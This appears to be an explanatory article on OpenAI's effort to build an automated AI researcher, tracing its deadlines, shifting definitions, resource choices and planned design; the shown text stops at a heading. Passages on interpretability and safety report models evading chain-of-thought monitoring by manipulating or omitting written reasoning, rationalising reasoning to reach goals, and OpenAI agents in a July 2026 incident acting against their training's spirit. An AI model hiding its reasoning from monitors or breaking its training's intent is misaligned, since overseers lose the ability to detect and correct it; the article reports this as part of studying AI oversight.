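# OpenAI's concentration of research on an automated AI researcher

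## What OpenAI announced in March 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is trying to build an automated AI researcher, a system that would carry out whole research projects by itself while people set its goals. OpenAI described the plan to *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026. Will Douglas Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported on 20 March that the company had made the system its "North Star" for the next few years. Heaven had interviewed Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that week. The new goal would combine several strands of OpenAI's research: reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer; agents, which use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task; and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

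OpenAI planned to have "an autonomous AI research intern", a system that could take on a small number of specific research problems, by September 2026. In 2028 it planned to follow the intern with a fully automated system in which many agents work together. The Information had already reported in October 2025 that Pachocki expected AI to do research at an intern's level by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

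Pachocki told Heaven that the intern would handle tasks "that would take a person a few days". A company can roughly check that by timing people on some tasks and giving similar ones to the system. OpenAI's description of the 2028 system is harder to test because that system is supposed to handle problems too large or complex for people, so there may be no human time to compare it with. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared that the company had met the intern goal by its own measurements, and kept March 2028 as the date for the full researcher.

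The problems that Heaven lists go well beyond AI and include new proofs and conjectures in mathematics and physics, questions in biology and chemistry, and business and policy dilemmas. Heaven adds that, in theory, the system could take any problem that a person can put into text, code or whiteboard scribbles. A biologist who needs a new laboratory experiment would still need a person or a machine to do it, though. AI research has less of this difficulty because most of it consists of writing code and running it on computers.

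Pachocki told Heaven that models were getting close to working "indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do", and that the eventual result would be something like "a whole research lab in a data center". These are forecasts about systems that did not yet exist, made by the person responsible for the programme. He also said that people should stay in charge and set the goals.

Other well-known lines from the article are the journalist's words. "Throwing everything" comes from the headline, and Heaven wrote that OpenAI was "throwing its resources" into the project. Neither phrase measures how many people or how much computing power OpenAI moved. Heaven also paraphrases Pachocki's view that OpenAI now has most of what it needs, and mentions similar promises from rival companies alongside it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speaks of building a country of geniuses in a data centre,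 and Demis Hassabis told Heaven in 2022 that he had started DeepMind to solve the world's hardest problems.

### Who Pachocki is and what he decides

Pachocki sets OpenAI's long-term research goals, so an interview with him amounted to an announcement. He became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left the company. According to OpenAI (2024), he had led research projects there since 2017 and had served as director of research. In that job he led the development of GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. He has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. He shapes the direction of research with Mark Chen, whose job includes deciding which projects get the company's chips.

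He was still chief scientist at the end of November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog that follows AI, discusses an essay in which he proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The essay also included some of OpenAI's internal measurements, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

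### What "North Star" means

OpenAI uses "North Star" to mean a guiding goal, not as the codename of a model or secret project. In Heaven's article, the phrase is singular and refers to the automated researcher. OpenAI later used it for other goals too.

In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki named three main goals for the company in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher, speed up science and economic growth, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) By September Pachocki was calling these goals the company's "three north stars". OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* also has "Personal AGI, North Stars" in its title, and the team trains models for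 ChatGPT and other products.

The automated researcher comes first in Pachocki's September list, and he calls that item "by far the most urgent". As Pachocki (2026) describes it in *An Alien Mind*, the item also covers using the automated researcher to work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people would want) and finding ways to keep people involved in the process by which AI improves itself. Much of the essay is a warning, and Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that Pachocki used it to call for voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

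These later documents confirm Heaven's report that OpenAI had refocused its research. Pachocki writes that the company directs its research towards AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also writes that OpenAI does not give mathematics special priority, because it feels that self-improving AI and automated alignment research are urgent. But "everything" in the March headline was too strong, since two of OpenAI's three goals concern the wider economy and products for individual users.

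### From language models to a research agent

The system OpenAI has in mind starts from a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns from vast amounts of data. A reasoning model is then trained further to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a hard problem, it may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Pachocki says that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up this kind of training. The first reasoning models reached the public in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models...* quotes him telling *Nature* that what the models do is a form of reasoning, though not necessarily the same as the human kind.

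The further stage relies on reinforcement learning, or RL. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the network to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, scoring can be as simple as comparing two numbers. Much of research has no known answer to compare against. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether an experiment was worth doing. Pachocki writes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. This matters a good deal for an automated researcher, because choosing a promising question is among the hardest things to score.

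An agent is a model that can use tools over many steps. It might open a file, change some code, run it, read the error message and try again. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and by March 2026 the company was saying that most of its technical staff used it. Heaven reports, in paraphrase, that Pachocki regards Codex as a very early version of the AI researcher. Quoted directly, Pachocki says only that he expects it "to get fundamentally better". Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection to OpenAI, told Heaven that the success of coding agents explains much of the excitement about automated science, and that whether they can succeed outside coding remains a question.

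Suppose a researcher has trained a small model that answers 61 per cent of a set of test questions correctly. She suspects that it would do better with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the network. She hands the experiment to an agent, telling it to reproduce the 61 per cent result, halve the learning rate and leave everything else alone, run the same test, and report back.

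The agent first finds the training code and runs it unchanged. If the score is 54 per cent instead of the original 61, something differs from the original set-up, perhaps the version of a software library, and the agent has to find the cause before it goes on. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a later change in the score came from the learning rate. Once the agent has reproduced the original result, it changes the learning rate, trains the model again and runs the test. It then reports both scores and any problems. If the new score is 62 per cent, the researcher still has to decide whether the extra point is an improvement or luck, and may ask for several more runs.

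OpenAI's definition of a research intern covers this sort of work, a well-defined task under human direction. The researcher in the example had the idea, chose the test and will judge the result. An automated AI researcher would also have to do much of that. It would need to notice that the learning rate was worth investigating, choose between that experiment and many others, and decide what to try next. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

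### Running costs and self-improvement

All of this takes computing power, both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the trained model. An agent that works for days, writing out its reasoning at every step and starting other agents to help, needs far more inference than a chatbot that writes one short reply. The price of inference will therefore strongly affect whether a research lab in a data centre is affordable.

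That price has been falling fast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. If the trend held, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They call the estimate conservative, but note that more advanced models might need much more computing power for each task, which would offset some of the saving.

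Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research makes it possible to run faster, more capable or more numerous AI systems, and these may speed up the research further. The loop can begin without a fully automated researcher. An AI system that prepares better training data for its successor already contributes to it, and the DeepMind group thinks it plausible that this is happening now. Full automation would probably make the effect largest, because people would no longer limit the pace of each round.

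The speed of such a loop would depend on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Let x be AI capability and k a constant. If capability grows in proportion to its level, so that dx/dt = kx, growth is exponential and x doubles in a fixed time. If better AI also raises the growth rate, for instance so that dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes less time than the last. Under this equation, capability starting at x₀ would become infinite at time 1/(kx₀). Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it underlies many scenarios of an "intelligence explosion".

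No real process reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues note that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In nature, such growth typically runs into limits and levels off into an S-shaped curve. For AI research, the limits might be computing power or the steps that still need a person, and nobody yet knows how soon they would take effect. Pachocki is more confident, writing that he has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He bases this on internal results, but his essay gives no figures for them.

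## The goal, its deadlines and how its wording has changed

OpenAI's leaders were describing this goal in public nearly seven months before Heaven's article appeared. In *Automating Discovery*, a talk for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Pachocki (2025) called automating research "the big goal that we are working towards". He used two recent contests to explain what was still missing. In the AtCoder finals, where programmers spent ten hours on a single problem, an OpenAI system beat everyone except one contestant, who had found an approach the system never considered. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI model solved five problems and made no progress on the sixth. Pachocki thought both the winning program and the sixth problem required a new insight, and he said OpenAI was seeking this kind of insight.

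A month later he and Mark Chen appeared on *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The episode opens with the words "The big thing that we are targeting is producing an automated researcher". The speaker then explains that this means automating the discovery of new ideas.

### The October 2025 livestream

OpenAI first set dates for the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day it announced a new corporate structure (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a large amount of computing power. It then planned to develop a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and, by March 2028, "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher". The Decoder's *OpenAI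 targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called this OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research.

Altman was more tentative, calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by the first date and "a legitimate AI researcher" by the second. In a post on X, he said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Both men warned that the dates might be wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

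Altman also argued that a dated goal like this was more useful than trying again to define AGI, because OpenAI could specify what it meant by an automated researcher. But on the livestream, neither he nor Pachocki said how much an intern would have to speed up OpenAI's researchers, or what a system would have to do before they called it a legitimate researcher.

Pachocki proposed tracking progress by how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can do. He put the current models at about five hours, based on how they compared with the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. Nine days later, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that AI could do software engineering tasks that take a person "more than an hour". The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a contest problem has a precise statement and an automatic score,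 and much ordinary software work has neither. But how hard it is to reach a target of "a few days" depends on which tasks OpenAI counts.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It gave no measurement to support this figure. It argued that systems able to win hard intellectual contests must be most of the way there. That inference is weaker than it looks if what remains is the kind of insight that Pachocki had found missing in August.

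The day after the livestream, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information questioned the timetable in a headline asking how realistic the 2028 date was. She noted how specific Pachocki's prediction was and wrote that AI able to improve itself through research had long been "the holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. She thought this goal was one reason OpenAI had invested heavily in coding, since models that write good code could take over some of the work of running experiments.

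Her article came before coding agents had spread through OpenAI. By the following spring, Pachocki was citing their growth as a clear signal that the company was on track.

### What Pachocki meant by an intern in spring 2026

The best-known description of the intern, in Heaven's March 2026 article, is of a system that works on a few specific research problems "by itself". Those two words are Heaven's; he quotes only the phrase "an autonomous AI research intern" as OpenAI's. Pachocki's own quoted definition is a system to which people can delegate tasks of a few days.

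Pachocki said in the same interview that AI could now do experiments in a weekend that would once have taken him a week of coding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. But he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

Pachocki distinguished the intern from the full researcher most clearly that spring on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. In The Transcript Desk's copy-edited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he says they differ in how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern needs a particular technical idea to work on, such as a proposed change to a model or a different way of running an evaluation. He did not expect to have a system in 2026 that could act on an order like "Go solve alignment", though he thought OpenAI might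 get there eventually. He added that anyone using an intern to build something larger would still have to supervise it and recognise which pieces fitted together.

### The June and September 2026 wording

The description of the full researcher changed on 8 June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki wrote of speeding up research and "increasingly" automating it, with a system that stayed "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". They wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research", working "in tandem with our own researchers".

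The October target was defined by what a system could do. The June sentence is a forecast that agents will do a significant fraction of OpenAI's work, with no number given. OpenAI could reach that fraction without a fully automated researcher, by giving agents all its routine experiments while people kept the hard projects. It could also build such a researcher but still leave much of the work to people because of cost or safety.

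When OpenAI declared the intern goal met three months later, it defined an intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also once again described the full researcher as a system with a deadline, reporting "strong progress" towards creating one by March 2028. It described this system as able to "work under human supervision".

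| Date and source | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025, a16z podcast | "an automated researcher" | None |
| 28 October 2025, OpenAI livestream | Interns that "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | September 2026 |
| | "fully automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| 20 March 2026, Heaven | "an autonomous AI research intern" | September 2026 |
| | "fully automated multi-agent research system" (Heaven's words) | 2028 |
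| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | "a significant fraction of our research", with AI and people "in tandem" | March 2028 |
| 6 September 2026, OpenAI | "well-defined research tasks under human direction" | Declared met |
| | "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" | March 2028 |

### How the definitions differ

The task length OpenAI specifies for the intern has stayed fairly stable since March 2026. OpenAI tightened it in one respect by changing a few days of "a person's" time to a few days of a skilled researcher's, which is a higher standard. But the September definition is looser in that it requires only some of the intern's tasks to be that long, so most could be much shorter, and it sets no success rate. OpenAI has never given a task length for the full researcher. The closest it came was the phrase "larger research projects" in the livestream.

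The wording changed more on human steering. In March the intern was described as "autonomous" and, in Heaven's paraphrase, working "by itself". By September the description was "under human direction". A system could fit both descriptions if a person set its task and then left it alone until it finished. But only "direction" also covers a researcher stepping in halfway to correct a mistake. The difference affects how far OpenAI's published figures support its announcement, since more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention.

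Some of the apparent change comes from comparing a reporter's summary with the company's definition. Pachocki had already said on the podcast in the spring that an intern would need specific ideas from people and supervision on anything large. The September wording is close to what he said then and further from the word "autonomous".

In October 2025, the interns were supposed to "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. The September definition omits that requirement, so a system that did well-defined tasks without speeding anyone up would now meet the goal. OpenAI writes separately that its findings fit a broad internal impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

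OpenAI published this definition in the same document in which it declared success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that one company chose the target, defined it, measured the results and judged whether it had succeeded. The objection is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the whole standard afterwards, because six months earlier Pachocki had already committed to tasks of a few days.

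Nobody at OpenAI has claimed that the intern chooses its own research questions. It is less clear whether the full researcher would. Kahn describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input, but that is his explanation, not OpenAI's wording. Pachocki said at the October livestream that "high level goal setting" would remain human, in reply to a question about how people will find meaning once AI does many of today's jobs. In June he and Altman wrote that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing".

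OpenAI's promise that people will set the goals would allow a system to make nearly all the smaller research decisions. Someone who tells a system to solve alignment has set the goal, but the system would then have to decide which theory to try, which experiments to run and when to give up on a line of work.

### Retreat or clarification

The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated the June post as a retreat, with OpenAI "backing away from fully autonomous AI research by 2028". The article left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The post's wording supports the idea of a retreat, since it dropped "fully automated", added "may" and described people as partners in the research.

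The line in the headline is weaker evidence. Altman and Pachocki wrote it in a passage about the place of AI in people's lives, well before they discussed their research plans. Almost immediately afterwards, they predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. People who have lowered their expectations of the technology don't usually make such predictions.

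The other reading is that OpenAI was spelling out who stays in charge. Pachocki had said in October, and again in March, that people would go on setting the goals, so this part of the June post was not new. His September essay also fits this reading, since he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is not "getting there" but doing so in a way that keeps people part of the process.

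The idea that OpenAI was clarifying its position explains well what it said about goals, but explains the phrase "in tandem" less well. That phrase suggests people doing research alongside the AI, whereas the October livestream had promised a system that delivers larger projects autonomously, so OpenAI did weaken its public commitment on that point.

The September restatement restored both the system and its March 2028 date, so OpenAI had not retreated to only forecasting the system's share of the work. But it left out the word "fully", and the "human supervision" it mentioned could mean anything from approving a plan once a month to correcting the system every hour. OpenAI could therefore announce success in March 2028 with a system that needs far more help than its October 2025 wording implied.

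OpenAI also attached conditions to the work in September, writing that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and that it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. It could therefore miss a 2028 deadline either because the system fell short or because the company chose to hold back.

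Sixteen months before the deadline, OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 21 November 2026).

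## Which research moved to the centre and which gave way

A guiding goal changes a laboratory mainly by changing how it divides scarce resources, which at OpenAI include chips and experienced researchers. Suppose one team in such a laboratory asks for 2,000 chips to improve video generation, and another asks for the same chips to train a coding agent to notice failed experiments and restart them. If the laboratory runs 500 experiments a month and the better agent saves a researcher two hours on each, the second project saves 1,000 hours a month, including some for the video team. A laboratory that wants to automate its own research will therefore tend to favour research tools over results in any one field.

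Pachocki writes that OpenAI spends a lot of time working out how abilities carry over between tasks and which skills will matter most in the next few years, so that it can advance those skills.

Pachocki, Chen and their colleagues still choose the research directions, even though agents have taken over much of the coding. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents.

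Chen, who decided which projects got chips, gained more responsibilities in the same month as the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Altman was passing oversight of safety to Chen and oversight of security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman wanted to concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres.

### Reasoning models, agents and interpretability

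Heaven's article named three strands of research that the new goal would bring together. The earlier learning-rate experiment shows how two of them, reasoning and agents, contribute. When the agent's first run scores 54 per cent instead of 61, training in reasoning helps the model list possible causes, think of a test to tell them apart and drop wrong guesses. Training as an agent lets it act on its plan by opening the configuration file, installing an older software library and running the code again. The model needs both because it might otherwise name the right cause without being able to check it, or run many tests without learning anything from them.

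Interpretability mostly helps the people in charge. Pachocki compares it to neuroscience because researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network but still can't describe its overall behaviour in terms they fully understand. He wants to use a model's internal workings to train better monitors, which would examine its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) as well as its written reasoning.

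Until now OpenAI has relied mainly on its models' written reasoning. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read that reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. The method depends on developers rewarding a model only for its results and never scoring the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the value of this while developing reasoning models, and that it hid the chain of thought in o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, largely to protect the reasoning from such scoring.

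OpenAI's evaluations now indicate that it can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. According to Pachocki, one cause is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise. He adds that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. He thinks these problems may be solvable, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. An automated researcher that works for days with little supervision would need monitoring more than a chatbot would, so interpretability has a practical role in the plan.

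Pachocki also argues that safety research and general AI research have usually advanced together. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. It was both a safety technique and key to the first AI assistants. His other example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which reasoning models made possible. Both examples support keeping the two kinds of research under one goal. They don't establish that safety will advance fast enough, and Pachocki warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

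### A narrow programme since 2017

By Pachocki's account, OpenAI began to narrow its research around 2017, when it saw that several of its projects kept improving as it gave them more computing power: self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself; robotics; and language modelling with recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time. The language work led towards the GPT models. OpenAI then sought much more computing power than it had originally planned for, and turned its research increasingly towards "a small number of very scalable directions".

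A method is scalable in this sense if it keeps getting better as its developers use more computing power. A network that learns to predict text usually improves with more data and training, while a hand-written list of grammar rules works no better on a larger computer. This difference guided OpenAI's choice of projects. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, and writes that meaningful progress on algorithms tends to accompany access to computing power. A laboratory that believes this has little reason to pursue a technique that helps a small model but not one a thousand times larger.

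Pachocki calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". In ordinary scaling, a company uses extra computing power for a larger training run. With an automated researcher, it could also use that power to run more research agents and try out more ideas. He defends both policies as the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier.

Pachocki's history makes the automated researcher look like the continuation of an old policy, but it is the recollection of someone who led much of the work and now defends a similar bet. He writes that the language project was the most notable of the three early projects "in retrospect", which suggests that its importance was less obvious at the time. OpenAI's success with language models shows that one narrow bet worked, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company might have found in the directions it did not pursue.

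### Mathematics without special priority

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field OpenAI ranked lower because of the new goal, since Pachocki has said so. He wrote in his September essay that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research "with additional focus", but considered other work more urgent. He had taken the same position in March.

OpenAI's models nevertheless produced a series of major mathematical results that year. In May the company published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results, each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial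 progress on one. The results were in fields including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and coding theory, the study of how to send data so that a receiver can correct errors.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* added three results on 26 October. One concerned local smoothing, a question about how waves spread out, and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the size of sets containing a line segment in every direction. Another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force.

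At least one of these results, the May disproof, came from OpenAI's evaluation of an unreleased model rather than from a project to build an automated mathematician. In August, OpenAI wrote that it continued to test models on open research problems during development. The problems served as a very hard exam for models it was building anyway, which helps explain how a low priority could yield such results.

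The source of the October results is less certain. OpenAI calls them "model results", which could refer to either a general model or one trained specially for mathematics. The earlier practice makes a general model more likely.

A general model can become very good at mathematics without much special attention, because a program can check the answers to many mathematical problems. OpenAI could therefore put most of its effort into AI research and still see larger gains in mathematics.

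Mathematics did take some staff time. For the October release, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the new proofs. The experts recommended three different ways of releasing the proofs. OpenAI also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Pachocki's statements rule out mathematics as a leading goal of OpenAI's training, but the company could still have done a good deal of work on finding, checking and publishing results.

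### The closing of Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is the product most often said to have been dropped because of the company's new focus. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, four days after Heaven's article appeared, that it would close the app, the website and the API that let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI presented the original Sora model in early 2024 and launched the Sora app, which let people insert themselves into short videos, in September 2025. Axios reports that the app reached the top of Apple's App Store chart and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January, downloads had fallen 45 per cent. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters to it for AI video. Sora's closing ended that deal before any money changed hands, according to a source familiar with the matter.

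OpenAI gave focus and growing demand for computing power as its reasons for shutting down the Sora video app. An unnamed spokesperson added, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), that Sora's research team would continue to work on world simulation for robotics. World simulation means teaching a model to predict how objects move and affect one another, so that a robot could, for example, anticipate what will happen when it pushes a cup.

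The spokesperson's statement does not mention the automated researcher, and Axios does not connect the two. Axios thought OpenAI was putting capital, chips and enterprise products ahead of experimental bets because Anthropic and Google were competing harder. It added that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power for both research and commercial work.

Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, put more weight on financial reasons. She described OpenAI as in a hurry to turn a profit, or at least to lose less, and wrote that Sora seemed to have used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it. Unnamed industry sources told her that Sora had also fallen behind competing video models. In the same period, OpenAI reversed its plans to add video generation to ChatGPT and raised another $10 billion,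 bringing its latest funding round to more than $120 billion.

Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts focus* (2026) cited other outlets' reports that Sora took a great deal of computing power to run, and its headline presented the closure as a shift to coding AI. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributed the closure to operating costs, stronger competition and changing corporate priorities.

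These explanations account well for Sora's closing even without the goal of building an automated researcher. Sora was losing users and taking up scarce chips, and a company with quite different research goals might have closed it too. The new goal may have made OpenAI value those chips more. But the main evidence for a direct link is that the two announcements came four days apart, and a company would normally discuss closing such a product for longer than that.

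### Coding products and the automated researcher

Even if the cuts served coding products and revenue, they could also have served the automated researcher, because OpenAI sells Codex to programmers and also uses it as the starting point for that system. For example, a single training run could teach Codex to recover from errors during a six-hour task. Both a bank that pays for Codex and an OpenAI researcher testing a change to a training method could then give it longer jobs.

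To inform the public about recursive self-improvement, OpenAI published figures on its researchers' growing use of agents. It also uses these figures in its case to business customers. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about how customers come to spend more on AI as models improve, cites them as an example.

The two purposes diverge when customers and researchers want different things. Most paying customers want an agent that is cheap, quick and dependable on ordinary software. An automated researcher needs to pursue a question for days and judge uncertain results, even if each attempt is expensive. OpenAI's motives would be clearer from how it divided Sora's former computing power between serving Codex customers and running training and internal experiments than from the date Sora closed.

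OpenAI also kept working in fields with no obvious connection to automated AI research. Its *Research* page lists a new image generator, Images 2.6, from 4 November 2026, and a study from two days later of how agents handle everyday work in biology laboratories. OpenAI kept working on image generation even though it dropped its video app. Pachocki also mentions a "deep investment" in ChatGPT's ability to give health information. All this work fits OpenAI's other two goals better.

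### Safety research joins the main programme

In July 2026 OpenAI brought its safety and research organisations together under a new vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, was leaving at the same time. Stan wrote that his departure followed a long series of safety staff departures and disbanded safety teams at OpenAI.

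Given that history, safety may have lost ground in the merger. A safety team outside the research organisation can object to a project without answering to the people who run it, but a team inside can influence a model much earlier, while researchers are still choosing how to train it. OpenAI reported in September that it had integrated safety work more deeply into each model's lifecycle and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which would be easier in a combined organisation. We can't tell from the timing of Heidecke's exit whether he objected to the merger or to the focus on automated research. Several later resignations concerned safety more than the choice of research topics.

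Alignment research is part of the March goal. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and gives this as part of its reason for building one. The work it hopes to automate includes improving two families of training methods. Pachocki describes both families and their weaknesses.

The first family adds good behaviour to what reinforcement learning rewards. Usually another AI scores the model's actions by how well they follow a written standard. Pachocki writes that this can be very effective on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. He writes that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

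The second family relies on what a model learns from text during pretraining. Developers can write training texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters in the text it learned from. If they later train the model hard to reach difficult goals, it may still produce reasoning that sounds principled while distorting that reasoning to justify whatever helps it succeed.

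An automated researcher could help by trying many versions of both methods and testing each in unfamiliar situations. Someone also has to decide whether a model that passed the tests has learned a principle or only how to pass. This is harder to automate than running the tests, and current training methods improve this kind of judgement slowly.

Pachocki reports progress by human researchers. He writes that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to benefit from some important advances OpenAI had worked on for a long time, and that it was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

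### The November tally of researcher effort

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second report on research acceleration, with a section on how its researchers spend their time. The company classified their contributions by area and counted them in workweeks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the count for safety and alignment rose 77 per cent from January to September, and no other area OpenAI tracked had a larger absolute rise.

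This is the best available figure on where OpenAI's researchers put their effort, and it is evidence against the idea that safety work shrank as the company pursued automation. But OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for that effort, not a full count of the time they worked.

A rise of 77 per cent also does not show what share of OpenAI's research went to safety. If the total count across all areas had grown by 40 per cent over the same months, safety's share would have risen by about a quarter, for example from 10 per cent to 12.6 per cent. If the total had also grown by 77 per cent, safety's share would not have changed. Comparing absolute increases has a similar limit, because it favours areas that were already large. An area that grows from 100 workweeks to 177 adds 77, while one that triples from 20 to 60 adds only 40.

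OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The transfers are the clearest sign in the tally that other work gave way, because hiring can enlarge safety research without taking anyone from another area. The incident makes the trend harder to interpret, since September came only about two months after it. Some of the extra work may have been repairs and new controls that would need fewer people once they were in place.

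The classification also groups quite different activities under safety. A researcher's week spent tightening the controls on a training environment and one spent teaching an agent to run alignment experiments could both count as safety work, though only the second would bring an automated researcher closer.

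## How the automated researcher is meant to work

OpenAI has not published a design for the automated researcher. But Heaven described a system of many agents, and Pachocki regards Codex as a very early version of it, so Codex today gives a fair idea of the plan. A person would state a question. A reasoning model would plan the work and divide it into subtasks, and agents would write code, run experiments and read the results. Tests or other agents would check the work, and the system would return a report.

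Suppose a researcher finds that a model got worse at arithmetic after her team trained it on conversations. She asks the system to find out why and suggest a fix. This is harder than the learning-rate experiment because she hasn't said which experiments to run.

### The question and the plan

Codex already accepts requests like this in ordinary English, but it can be hard to tell what the person wants. The researcher would reject a fix that improved the model's arithmetic by ruining its ability to converse, though she may not have thought to say so. Pachocki uses "goal alignment" to mean whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, including whether it can work with people and try to understand their objectives. OpenAI has not disclosed how much background a person would have to give the 2028 system, or when it would stop and ask for more.

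Next, a reasoning model would list possible causes. The conversations might contain too few numbers, or the extra training might have changed the network too much. Or the retrained model's arithmetic may be fine, but a crude scoring program may be marking correct answers wrong because the model now writes "That comes to 42" instead of "42". A good plan would check the scoring first, because that takes minutes and could make days of training runs unnecessary.

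Codex can plan a job of this size, but OpenAI's researchers still give it very little of their high-level planning. The company has not said how the full automated researcher would decide that a plan had failed. In a project lasting weeks, that may matter more than the first plan.

### Dividing the work

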